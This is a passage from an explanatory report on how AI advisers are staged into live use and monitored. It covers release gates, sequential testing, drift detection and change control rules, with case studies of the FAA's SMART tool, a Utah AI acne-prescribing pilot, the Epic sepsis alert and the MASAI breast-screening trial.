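An average from a shadow run can hide a dangerous weakness. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate count of results for each combination of operating conditions, such as rain at night with little wind. They treat each hidden output as a "safe probe", a trial that can fail without hurting anyone, and add its result to the count for the conditions at the time. If the system is 80% sure that it was raining, 0.8 of the result goes to the rainy count and 0.2 to the dry one.

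Each situation gets an estimated success rate and a measure of how much remains unknown:

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (number of trials + 2)

Herd and colleagues tried this on a network that finds people in photographs taken from cars.

| Conditions | People found | Success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% | 0.01% |
| Clear day | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% | 0.05% |
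| Rainy night | 218 of 375 | 58% | 0.5% |
| Foggy dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 23% | 8.3% |

The overall figure describes clear days well but foggy mornings very badly. Twenty-two people is a small sample, but if the cases were independent, a detector with a true rate of 65% would do this badly less than once in 10,000 tries. An operator could respond by banning use in fog or by collecting more foggy data. The photographs came with labels showing where the people were, but in a shadow run someone has to work out the right answers.

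The method is better at finding weak spots than at proving that none exist. If the en-route adviser had 120 situations, 60,000 suggestions would give an average of 500 for each. By the 3/*n* rule, 500 error-free suggestions show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 170. Adding conditions would leave even fewer suggestions for each situation.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old results as much weight as new ones. Suppose the adviser made 146,000 suggestions over two years without an error, then made six errors in the next 6,000. Its recent error rate is 1 in 1,000, but its combined rate is about 1 in 25,000, which is still within the limit of 1 in 20,000. The method also can't cover conditions that nobody has listed.

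### Release gates for the invented adviser

A release gate is a point at which a team must provide specified evidence before exposure increases. Some hospital projects already use release gates. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a pathway in which a team must document stress tests, such as tests on scans distorted by metal implants, before the tool leaves its silent stage. The adviser and the gates in this table are hypothetical.

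| Stage | Exposure | Evidence needed to move on | Who signs | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | None | No climb through an occupied level in six months of unseen recordings | Developer's head of safety | Any such climb means more development |
| Simulation | None | 120,000 suggestions with no hazardous error, the simulator checked against real flights, and a measured acceptance rate for planted errors | Developer and operator's safety manager | An error that offline tests should have caught |
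| Shadow running | Ten sectors, output hidden | A pass on the sequential test explained below | Operator's safety manager and regulator | A fail on the same test |
| One sector, quiet traffic | 80 suggestions a day | 90 days with acceptable workload and successful practice without the adviser | Head of the control centre and regulator | One hazardous error that a controller accepts |
| Several sectors | 2,000 suggestions a day in ten sectors | Six months, including the storm season, with no more losses of separation than without the adviser | Operator's board and regulator | Seven hazardous errors in a month |
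| Full use | 6,400 suggestions a day in 32 sectors | A yearly review of the safety case | Operator's board and regulator | Sixteen hazardous errors in a month |

A retrained version would go back to offline tests whatever stage the old one had reached.

The first live stage produces only 7,200 suggestions in 90 days. Even with no errors, that would only show that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,400, which is far from enough to show that the system meets the limit, so the evidence about error rates has to come from the shadow run. The quiet sector is for watching the controllers, who see the advice on duty for the first time. Reviewers can record how long controllers take to check a suggestion and whether they notice when one is missing.

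One accepted hazardous error is reason enough to return an adviser to shadow running, although this will sometimes happen through bad luck. If controllers accept 30% of hazardous errors, an adviser exactly at its limit has about a 10% chance of being sent back during those 90 days. Returning to shadow running delays the operator by a few months, which is much less serious than spreading a fault to ten sectors.

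Staff should need signatures to advance a release to its next stage, but not to reverse it. A supervisor who sees something odd at 3 a.m. needs the authority to switch the adviser off without first proving that it is unsafe. The operator should also write the rules for reversing the release before each stage begins, since managers who have announced a launch date will find it easy to explain away an error.

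### Why repeated checks let bad systems through

Managers need to look at results during a stage in case something is badly wrong. But if they can also end the test as soon as the results look good, the adviser is more likely to pass by chance. Suppose the adviser errs once in 20,000 suggestions on average, and ten sectors in shadow running produce 60,000 suggestions a month. It has a 5% chance of making no errors in any one month. If the operator approves it after its first error-free month, it has a 46% chance of passing within a year.

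Counting every result from the start reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the operator extends the test by the usual formula after each error, for up to five errors, an adviser whose true error rate is exactly at the allowed limit still has about a 13% chance of passing.

The simplest remedy is to fix the trial's length in advance at 60,000 suggestions and allow no errors, but a good adviser can then fail because of one unlucky mistake. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets the operator check after every suggestion without raising the chance of a false pass.

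The test compares two possibilities. In one, the adviser is exactly at its limit of 1 in 20,000. In the other, it is five times better, at 1 in 100,000. After *n* suggestions and *k* hazardous errors, the results favour the better adviser by this ratio:

evidence ratio = e^(0.00004 × n) ÷ 5ᵏ

The likelihood ratio starts at 1. Each safe suggestion multiplies it by about 1.00004, where 0.00004 is the difference between the two failure rates being compared, and each error divides it by five. The adviser passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 1/20. Wald showed that if an adviser's failure rate is exactly at the limit, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it.

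The adviser passes after about 75,000 suggestions with no errors, and each error adds about 40,000 to that number. It fails if a second error comes within the first 5,600 suggestions or a third within the first 46,000. An adviser whose true error rate is a fifth of the allowed maximum would usually pass, after around 120,000 suggestions on average, which would take two months in ten sectors.

The shortest possible pass, at 75,000 suggestions, is therefore longer than the fixed test's 60,000. An adviser that errs once in 30,000 suggestions would probably fail even though it meets the limit, because the test is designed to pass only advisers that are clearly better than the limit. The operator has to choose both failure rates beforehand, since changing them after seeing the results would bring back the original problem. If reviewers find only 90% of the errors, the shortest pass rises to about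 83,000 suggestions.

### Protection during live use

An adviser that has passed every gate can still meet conditions outside its operating domain. Ordinary software can check for many of these directly by counting the aircraft in the sector, comparing the weather with the permitted range and detecting when a radar feed stops. Unusual combinations of conditions are harder to check for, so developers may add a statistical detector that measures how much the current traffic differs from the training data.

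Such a detector also makes errors. Suppose 2 of the adviser's 200 daily suggestions concern situations outside its domain, and the detector flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It would raise about six warnings a day, roughly two of them real. If every warning switched the adviser off, controllers would lose it about six times a day, usually because of a false alarm. A less sensitive detector would interrupt them less often but miss more situations outside the adviser's domain.

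When the adviser is switched off, a simpler system should take over. The self-driving car that Zhao and colleagues consider can fall back on a simple system that stops it, but the traffic in an air traffic sector can't all stop. The fallback there could be a conventional program that shows predicted conflicts and leaves the solutions to the controller. The display must also show which mode is active, because an empty screen could mean either that there are no conflicts or that the system isn't checking for them.

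The controller must be able to handle the traffic with only this fallback. If managers have raised a sector's limit from 15 aircraft to 18 because of the adviser, switching it off when the sector is full leaves the controller with three more aircraft than the old limit allowed. Managers should therefore keep the old limit until controllers have shown in a simulator that they can take over safely at the new one.

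Controllers also need regular practice working without the adviser. The operator could turn it off for one shift in ten, which would reduce its benefit by about a tenth. Choosing those shifts at random would also let the operator fairly compare the sector with and without the adviser, and notice any loss of skill early. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because controllers may concentrate harder than usual when they know the adviser is off.

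### How quickly does monitoring detect a decline?

An alarm that relies on counting rare errors is slow to detect a rise in the error rate. Ten sectors produce 60,000 suggestions a month, so an adviser at its limit makes three hazardous errors a month on average. Some months will have five or six by chance. An alarm set to go off at seven gives a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the true rate doubles to six a month, the alarm goes off in only about 39% of months. Detection then takes about two and a half months on average, during which the adviser makes around eight more hazardous errors than it would at its limit.

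| Use and alarm level | Errors expected at the limit | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sector, 2 in a month | 0.3 | 4% | 12% |
| Ten sectors, 6 in a month | 3 | 8% | 55% |
| Ten sectors, 7 in a month | 3 | 3% | 39% |
| Ten sectors, 15 in three months | 9 | 4% | 79% |
| 32 sectors, 16 in a month | 9.6 | 4% | 80% |

A doubling is hardly detectable with data from a single sector. Large-scale use makes it detectable much sooner, but exposes more people in the meantime. An alarm set at seven still works well for sudden failures, since a fivefold increase would trigger it in 99% of months. All these figures assume that somebody keeps reviewing suggestions as carefully as in the shadow run, which is a lot of work to keep up for years.

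A change in the inputs can show up much sooner than a change in errors. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested a drift detector on patient records used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The detector compares the distribution of 34 measurements in a new batch of patients with their distribution in a reference group. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every batch of 500 or more patients from a different hospital and raised no false alarms on 100 batches from the original one. By the 3/*n* rule, the false alarm rate is below about 3% per batch, but the true limit may be higher because the researchers drew the batches repeatedly from the same records.

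This detector only shows that the patients have changed, and the change may not matter. The right answer may also change while the inputs look the same, a case the researchers leave for future work. In air traffic control, for example, a new rule about which aircraft gets priority could make old advice wrong without changing the radar tracks. The operator therefore needs to monitor both the inputs and whether the advice is still correct, and an input alarm should lead to a review before anyone concludes that the adviser has got worse.

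There is little good documentation of how organisations stage and reverse releases in practice. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many recommendations about monitoring but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### What survives retraining

Developers usually respond to a decline by retraining the model, but that weakens the evidence for using it, because the old error count was measured on software that no longer runs. The developer can keep some of that evidence by running the new version on the recorded inputs from the shadow run and comparing its suggestions with the old ones. If 98% of the 60,000 are identical, the reviewers' judgements on those still apply, and only the other 1,200 need a new review. This works only if the developer kept those recordings out of the retraining. If the new version was trained on the old version's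 mistakes in those recordings, avoiding them there is little evidence of how it will perform on new traffic.

Retraining can also make the safeguards around the model less effective. Zhao and colleagues point out that a changed model fails in different ways, so a safety monitor may catch fewer of its failures. A monitor that blocked 99% of the old version's dangerous climbs might have no check for the late turns that the new version suggests.

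The new version can go through shadow running while controllers continue to use the old one. With ten sectors, collecting 75,000 suggestions takes about five and a half weeks, so a developer that retrained every month would replace each version before finishing its test.

### Change control plans in US medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some updates approved before they make them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, and FDA's 2025 version keeps them:

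- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make
- a protocol for developing and testing each change, with pass marks set in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If an update misses its pass mark, the plan no longer covers it, and releasing it anyway can lead to legal action.

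*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original device and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Using both comparisons is sensible because, if each version only had to come within 1.5 percentage points of the last, four updates could lose 6 points in total without any of them failing.

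Afdideh and colleagues show how a fixed reference catches this. In their sepsis experiment, the original model detected 72.3% of cases and a later version detected 70.2%. That was above the 66% minimum but more than 1.5 points below the original, so their system sent the later version for clinical review. The system also assesses the version in use separately from its proposed replacement. When the researchers gave it badly corrupted data, it rejected the replacement and raised an alarm about the version in use. A hospital in that position has no safe version to run, which is another reason to practise working without the software.

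The main objection to these plans is that they cover only changes someone can foresee. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that manufacturers of innovative AI often can't predict their changes, and that the real flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. This is a fair complaint about convenience but a weak safety objection, because an unforeseen change to a system that can kill people is a good reason for a new review.

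Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules specify which measurements should trigger a return to the old version, or at what level. Two manufacturers with similar products could therefore set very different limits. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and don't know what is holding manufacturers back.

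### Monitoring duties in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after release, follow a written monitoring plan and report serious incidents. A major modification requires a new assessment unless the provider defined the change in the original assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding change control plans for medical devices, similar to the American ones.

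The Commission was also supposed to write a binding template for monitoring plans. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance, due by 2 September 2027, that includes a non-binding template. The monitoring duties may apply before the guidance is published. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for monitoring and incident reporting for one group of regulated products, which includes medical devices. The Act's other high-risk requirements for those devices start two years later. An air traffic adviser's duties will be set by EASA's rules instead.

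Flexible guidance is defensible because no single template could suit both a lift and a cancer detector. But a provider can have a complete monitoring plan that doesn't state what result would make it withdraw the product. A regulator could let the provider choose the threshold but still require it to state one, along with the action that follows and the name of the person who must take it.

Incident reports can't be relied on to reveal a gradual decline in performance, because they describe individual events. If a detector goes from missing 5% of tumours to missing 8%, there may be no single case that anyone recognises as a malfunction. Afdideh and colleagues cite an analysis of 943 reports to the FDA about 823 AI devices, which found the reporting system inadequate for judging the devices' safety. That system doesn't count gradual decline as a reportable event. To detect it, someone has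 to know how many cases the software handled and check a sample of its answers. The hospital or control room has that information, but the duty to monitor falls mainly on the provider, so their contract needs to guarantee that the data reach the people who are supposed to act on them.

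## What do actual releases of AI advisers show?

Four releases, one in air traffic management and three in medicine, show how much the way AI advisers enter live use varies. The FAA's SMART tool suggests changes to flight routes and schedules. A pilot scheme in Utah lets an AI prescribe acne treatments. The Epic sepsis alert warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support for radiologists reading breast-screening images.

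| Release | Advice | Evidence before use | Stages | Published failure data | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, 2026 | New routes and times that avoid congestion | No safety evaluation made public | Three Washington-area airports, then all 22 en-route centres 50 days later | None | 180 reroutes, with average savings of time and fuel |
| Utah acne pilot, 2026 | A prescription from a short list | State approval of the pilot | A doctor's review loosens after 100 and 500 patients | None reported yet | Still running |
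| Epic sepsis alert | A warning that a patient may have sepsis | The developer's own tests | Each hospital decided for itself | Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of cases | Epic overhauled it in 2022 |
| MASAI, 2021 to 2026 | A cancer-risk score and marks on the image | Tests on past images | A randomised trial with a safety check partway | Cancers that appeared after a clear screening | More cancers found, with no sign of more missed |

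### SMART: advice on traffic flow

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) predicts, hours or days ahead, where too many flights will need the same airspace. If forecasters expect thunderstorms to close a busy route at 5 p.m., for example, the tool might suggest that some flights leave earlier or take a longer route. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, it combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing.

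A recommendation passes through several people before it affects a flight, as Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, explains:

1. FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia.
2. The command centre passes the recommendations to the facilities that manage the affected airspace.
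3. Local managers at those facilities decide whether to act on them.

Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so SMART's output is much less directly linked to a possible collision than the invented en-route adviser's. That adviser suggests a heading that a controller may read out within seconds.

SMART could still make a hazardous error. Suppose a sector can safely handle 15 aircraft at once. SMART predicts 9 for 6 p.m. and recommends sending 5 more. But 13 were already coming, so 18 arrive. The controller then has to keep 18 aircraft apart or refuse some of them, which moves the problem into the next sector. More often, a bad recommendation would only waste time and fuel.

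The FAA's strongest argument for SMART is that several people have hours to catch such a mistake. This is less protection than it seems if they all rely on the same traffic prediction, because an undercount would mislead them all. One mistake in a national tool can also overload several sectors at once, leaving neighbouring controllers less room to help each other.

#### Which parts are learned?

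The FAA has said little in public about which parts of SMART, if any, learned their behaviour from data. Its contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), says SMART continuously analyses schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict traffic flows. It uses the phrase "real-time predictive modeling" only for Flow Management Data and Services, the larger system that includes SMART. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) refers to an "AI engine" that analyses the data. Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

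None of these descriptions is precise enough to show which safety evidence the tool needs. A conventional program could predict congestion by adding up the flight plans that cross each sector, and engineers could check it with the usual methods. A learned model that predicts how storms reduce capacity would need evidence about its training data and about how it performs in weather missing from those data. If a language model wrote the recommendations, reviewers would also have to look for invented facts. Some members of Congress worry that SMART could "hallucinate" in this way, but nothing the FAA has announced shows that it uses a language model.

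#### From contract to nationwide use

The FAA announced on 22 June 2026 that it had chosen Air Space Intelligence to supply SMART and the larger system. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years. Live use began on 21 September, 13 weeks after the announcement, with flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington airports.

Whether 13 weeks was too short depends on how much of the software already existed. In the June announcement, the company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, called the software "commercially proven technology" that major airlines already use, while Duffy spoke of starting to develop two new software platforms. Both could be right if the company was adapting an airline product for the FAA.

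Airline experience would be useful evidence that the software runs reliably, but a "proven in use" argument is weaker when the new use differs from the old one. An airline uses such a tool to plan its own flights, while the FAA has to balance the flights of every airline. A route that suits one airline can crowd a sector for the others.

Members of Congress understood that a 90-day evaluation in the Washington area, due to end on 20 December, would come before any wider use. On 10 November, day 50, the FAA announced that it was expanding SMART to the airspace of all 22 en-route centres. The Raw Story article *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026) had described a plan for nationwide deployment by 2028.

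The expansion went from one region to the whole country without a publicly announced stage in between. When the FAA introduced ERAM, faults at the first two sites delayed the other 18 for years. Controllers rely on ERAM to see aircraft, so it needed more caution than a planning tool does. But the 50 days in Washington fell between the summer thunderstorms and the winter snow, the two conditions in which a congestion adviser is needed most. Testing in a second region with different weather would have been an easy addition.

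#### What 180 reroutes can show

When the FAA announced the expansion, it said that SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that each reroute saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The savings total 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons, from between three and four reroutes a day.

These figures measure benefit and don't include a count of errors. If reviewers had checked all 180 reroutes and found nothing hazardous, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about 1.7%, but only if the 180 were a fair sample of SMART's recommendations. They can't be, because they include only the advice that people accepted and carried out. If SMART had made 200 recommendations and the specialists had rejected 20 dangerous ones, the remaining 180 would show no failures even though the tool's failure rate was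 10%. The reroutes also exclude cases where SMART should have warned of congestion and didn't.

Completing the 90 days wouldn't have changed the statistics much. At the same pace, the evaluation would have produced 324 reroutes, which, with no errors, would have shown an error rate below about 0.9%. Showing a rate below 1 in 2,000 would have taken more than four and a half years. The lost 40 days matter more because the FAA could have used them to see how staff handled the advice in worse weather and to check the results against criteria it had set beforehand.

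An average saving of 10 minutes can also include flights that lost time. The FAA would get that average if 170 flights saved 12 minutes each and ten lost 24. The savings also rest on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on its original route, because it never flew that route. And if a rerouted flight delays others by arriving in a busier sector, the average for rerouted flights won't include those delays.

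Nobody outside the FAA can yet judge whether SMART's trade-offs are worthwhile. To do so, an independent analyst would need a log of every recommendation, including those people refused, with the predicted and actual traffic for each. The FAA may well have such a log. For ACAS X, the agency's researchers published both the near-collisions the system failed to prevent and those it caused, so outsiders could make that judgment.

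#### Questions from Congress

On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART until it answered their questions. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that several sources had told them frontline safety staff learned of the launch only days before it, or not at all (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026).

Their questions cover most of what an outside reviewer would want to know:

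- Did the FAA make a formal "In-Service Decision" before live use, and who made it?
- Did anyone complete and sign the usual safety risk document, and did the FAA waive or shorten any reviews to meet the launch date?
- Which AI models does SMART use, and how well do they work in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage?
- Can controllers override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and does anyone record this?
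- Which measurements would decide whether the 90-day evaluation had succeeded?

The lawmakers also asked whether SMART counts as "high-impact" AI under a White House budget office memorandum. According to their letter, the memorandum puts traffic control systems in that category and requires testing before use, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough training for operators. The FAA could argue that a planning tool doesn't control traffic. The lawmakers want any such decision in writing. That is reasonable, because an agency could otherwise avoid the requirements by describing its tool differently.

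Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool*). In their request, they said that frontline staff "apparently had little to no input into SMART's development" (Ortutay and Funk, 2026, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*).

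The FAA defends SMART as a tool that only makes recommendations. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, according to the Transportation Department, FAA personnel decide whether to follow them, and the tool neither controls aircraft nor replaces controllers. FAA head Bryan Bedford told Reuters that "we'll make much better decisions if we have better decision-making tools" (*FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, The Jerusalem Post). *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of the worries of Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia. The airlines' trade body has also supported the programme since June.

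The FAA did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion on 10 November. Two weeks later, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote again. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*, says they asked for the data the FAA had used to validate SMART and for its plans in case the software failed. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment, and they set a deadline of 30 November. The FAA declined to comment to Reuters and said it would respond directly to the lawmakers. No reply had become public by early December 2026.

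The lawmakers called SMART "largely untested", but the lack of published test reports doesn't show that the FAA skipped the tests, because an agency can test a system thoroughly and publish nothing. The lawmakers have also asked about errors, and the FAA keeps answering that people make the final decision. That doesn't show how often the advice is wrong, or how often overworked staff would accept wrong advice because of automation bias. The FAA could settle much of the argument by publishing its safety assessment. Its silence is harder to excuse than a private company's would be, because the FAA both runs the service and oversees its safety.

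#### The November ground stop

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, a communications failure led the FAA to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause, though many people suspected it.

Duffy first said that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). That alone didn't rule out SMART as the cause, because the failure was in the telecommunications network. The later accounts are more convincing. Duffy said that a project to replace old copper wire had overwhelmed the network with too much data (WGAU, *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*, 2026). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands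 of flights*, 2026). The two accounts are consistent, and neither involves SMART. Air Space Intelligence also denied that its products or their integration with FAA systems were involved.

SMART was cleared of causing this failure, but that doesn't show whether its advice is good. The ground stop does make the lawmakers' question about outages more pressing. Duffy said that data from the radars became inconsistent during the stop. A tool that combines 200 data streams has to detect when some of them are wrong, and its users need a way to plan traffic without it.

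### Utah: an AI that prescribes acne treatments

The Utah pilot has something that the FAA hasn't published for SMART, namely a schedule for reducing human review. It began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from a company called Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three steps:

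1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

Nolla's AI makes the initial choice of treatment, but only from a short list of topical ones. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications, but in those cases somebody had previously chosen the drug.

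The AI is an adviser only for the first 100 patients. From patient 101, it acts, because the patient may have started using the cream before a doctor looks at the decision. This is a much larger change than the move to weekly samples, but it comes after only a fifth as many patients.

If doctors find no hazardous errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3% by the 3/*n* rule. After 500 prescriptions without one, the bound falls to about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. If one of the 500 were hazardous, the bound would be about 0.9%. At a rate of 0.6%, an AI that treated 10,000 people would make 60 hazardous errors.

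This may be acceptable for acne creams, because the usual harm from a bad choice is irritated skin and the patient can stop using the cream. A 3% limit would be far too loose for an AI that prescribed blood thinners, so the 100-patient threshold shouldn't carry over to other drugs just because it worked for acne creams.

Some patients face a greater risk. For example, doctors avoid certain acne creams, such as tazarotene, during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first 500 would include about ten of them, and ten correct decisions would only show that the AI gets fewer than about 26% of such cases wrong. Running the pilot for longer would close this gap slowly. An ordinary program that asks about pregnancy and blocks the unsuitable creams would close it on the first day, and engineers could check that program by reading it.

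These bounds also assume that the reviewing doctors notice every error. They would be more likely to do so if, for at least some of the first 100 patients, they chose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The weekly sample that follows can detect only frequent errors. If doctors checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 100 was hazardous, they would see one about every five weeks. Reports from patients and pharmacists might reveal a serious problem sooner.

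As reported, the thresholds are based on the number of patients, not on results. Reaching the 100th patient shows how long the AI has been in use more than how safe it is. A proper release gate would also state how many errors send the AI back to the previous step. Even so, the stages are public and simple enough for anyone to work out what they can show, which is an advantage over a release whose criteria are hidden from outsiders.

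### The Epic sepsis alert: wide use before outside tests

By 2021, hundreds of US hospitals had adopted a sepsis alert from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked. The alert was a statistical model that Epic had fitted to past patient records. It repeatedly calculated a score for each patient from data already in the record, and a high score warned staff that the patient might be developing sepsis.

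Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

The researchers also counted what would happen if the alert went off at a score of 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended:

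| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The alert missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 88% of its warnings were false. Many of its correct warnings were about patients whom doctors were already treating. Only 183 were about patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one such patient.

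Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to their hospital first. This is a fair point about how hospitals should install such software, but it implies that the developer's figures didn't apply to a new hospital without tuning.

The same hospital had already had to switch the alert off by the time the study appeared. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) explains that it did so in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising spurious alarms. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem at other hospitals, where daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Monitoring only the number of alerts would have caught this within weeks, without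 anyone having to judge which alerts were right.

#### What changed afterwards

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. Ross (2022) reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, an article for the medical news site STAT, that the company now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics.

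The last change matters because doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so a model that uses the order as a clue can score well by reflecting that suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in the original model, using more than 77,000 hospital stays. The model scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but close to the 0.5 expected by chance on predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions.

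The invented en-route adviser could have the same flaw, because its inputs include the instructions already in force. If a controller has just told one of two aircraft to stop climbing, the adviser can infer the conflict from that instruction. It would do well in tests on recorded traffic but would not help a controller who had overlooked the conflict. Testers can check for this by scoring only the suggestions the adviser makes before the controller acts.

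Despite its poor score, the original alert was useful in at least one hospital. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial of it in a Cleveland emergency department (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System*). Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for some of the 598 patients, while the rest received standard care. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. Patients in the alert group also spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. This was a small trial in one department, and the pharmacists' involvement may explain part of the benefit. Still, it shows that measuring an adviser's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether the people using it will do better. That requires comparing patients treated with and without the tool.

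### MASAI: a randomised trial of breast screening

MASAI made that comparison on a much larger scale. Two radiologists normally read each breast-screening image in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. It did more than advise, because a score below 10 removed the second reader without anyone deciding that for the individual case.

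Tests on past images had suggested that AI-supported mammography screening would be safe, but the researchers also planned a check partway through the trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of that check. The researchers had decided beforehand that the AI group had to have more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women. After about 80,000 women had enrolled, the figure was 6.1, compared with 5.1 for standard reading. This was a release gate with a numerical pass mark, but the mark was low, because an AI group that found a third fewer cancers than the control group would still have passed.

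*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results on detection. Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers and those without it found 262, in groups of almost equal size. False positive rates were similar, at 1.5% of women with AI support and 1.4% without. Screening with AI support took 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

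Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. Some of these would never have harmed the patient, and treatment itself does harm. The detection rate also doesn't measure how many cancers the radiologists missed.

#### Cancers that appeared later

The researchers estimated how many cancers screening missed by following the women for two years and counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, and others are new and fast-growing. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

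| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
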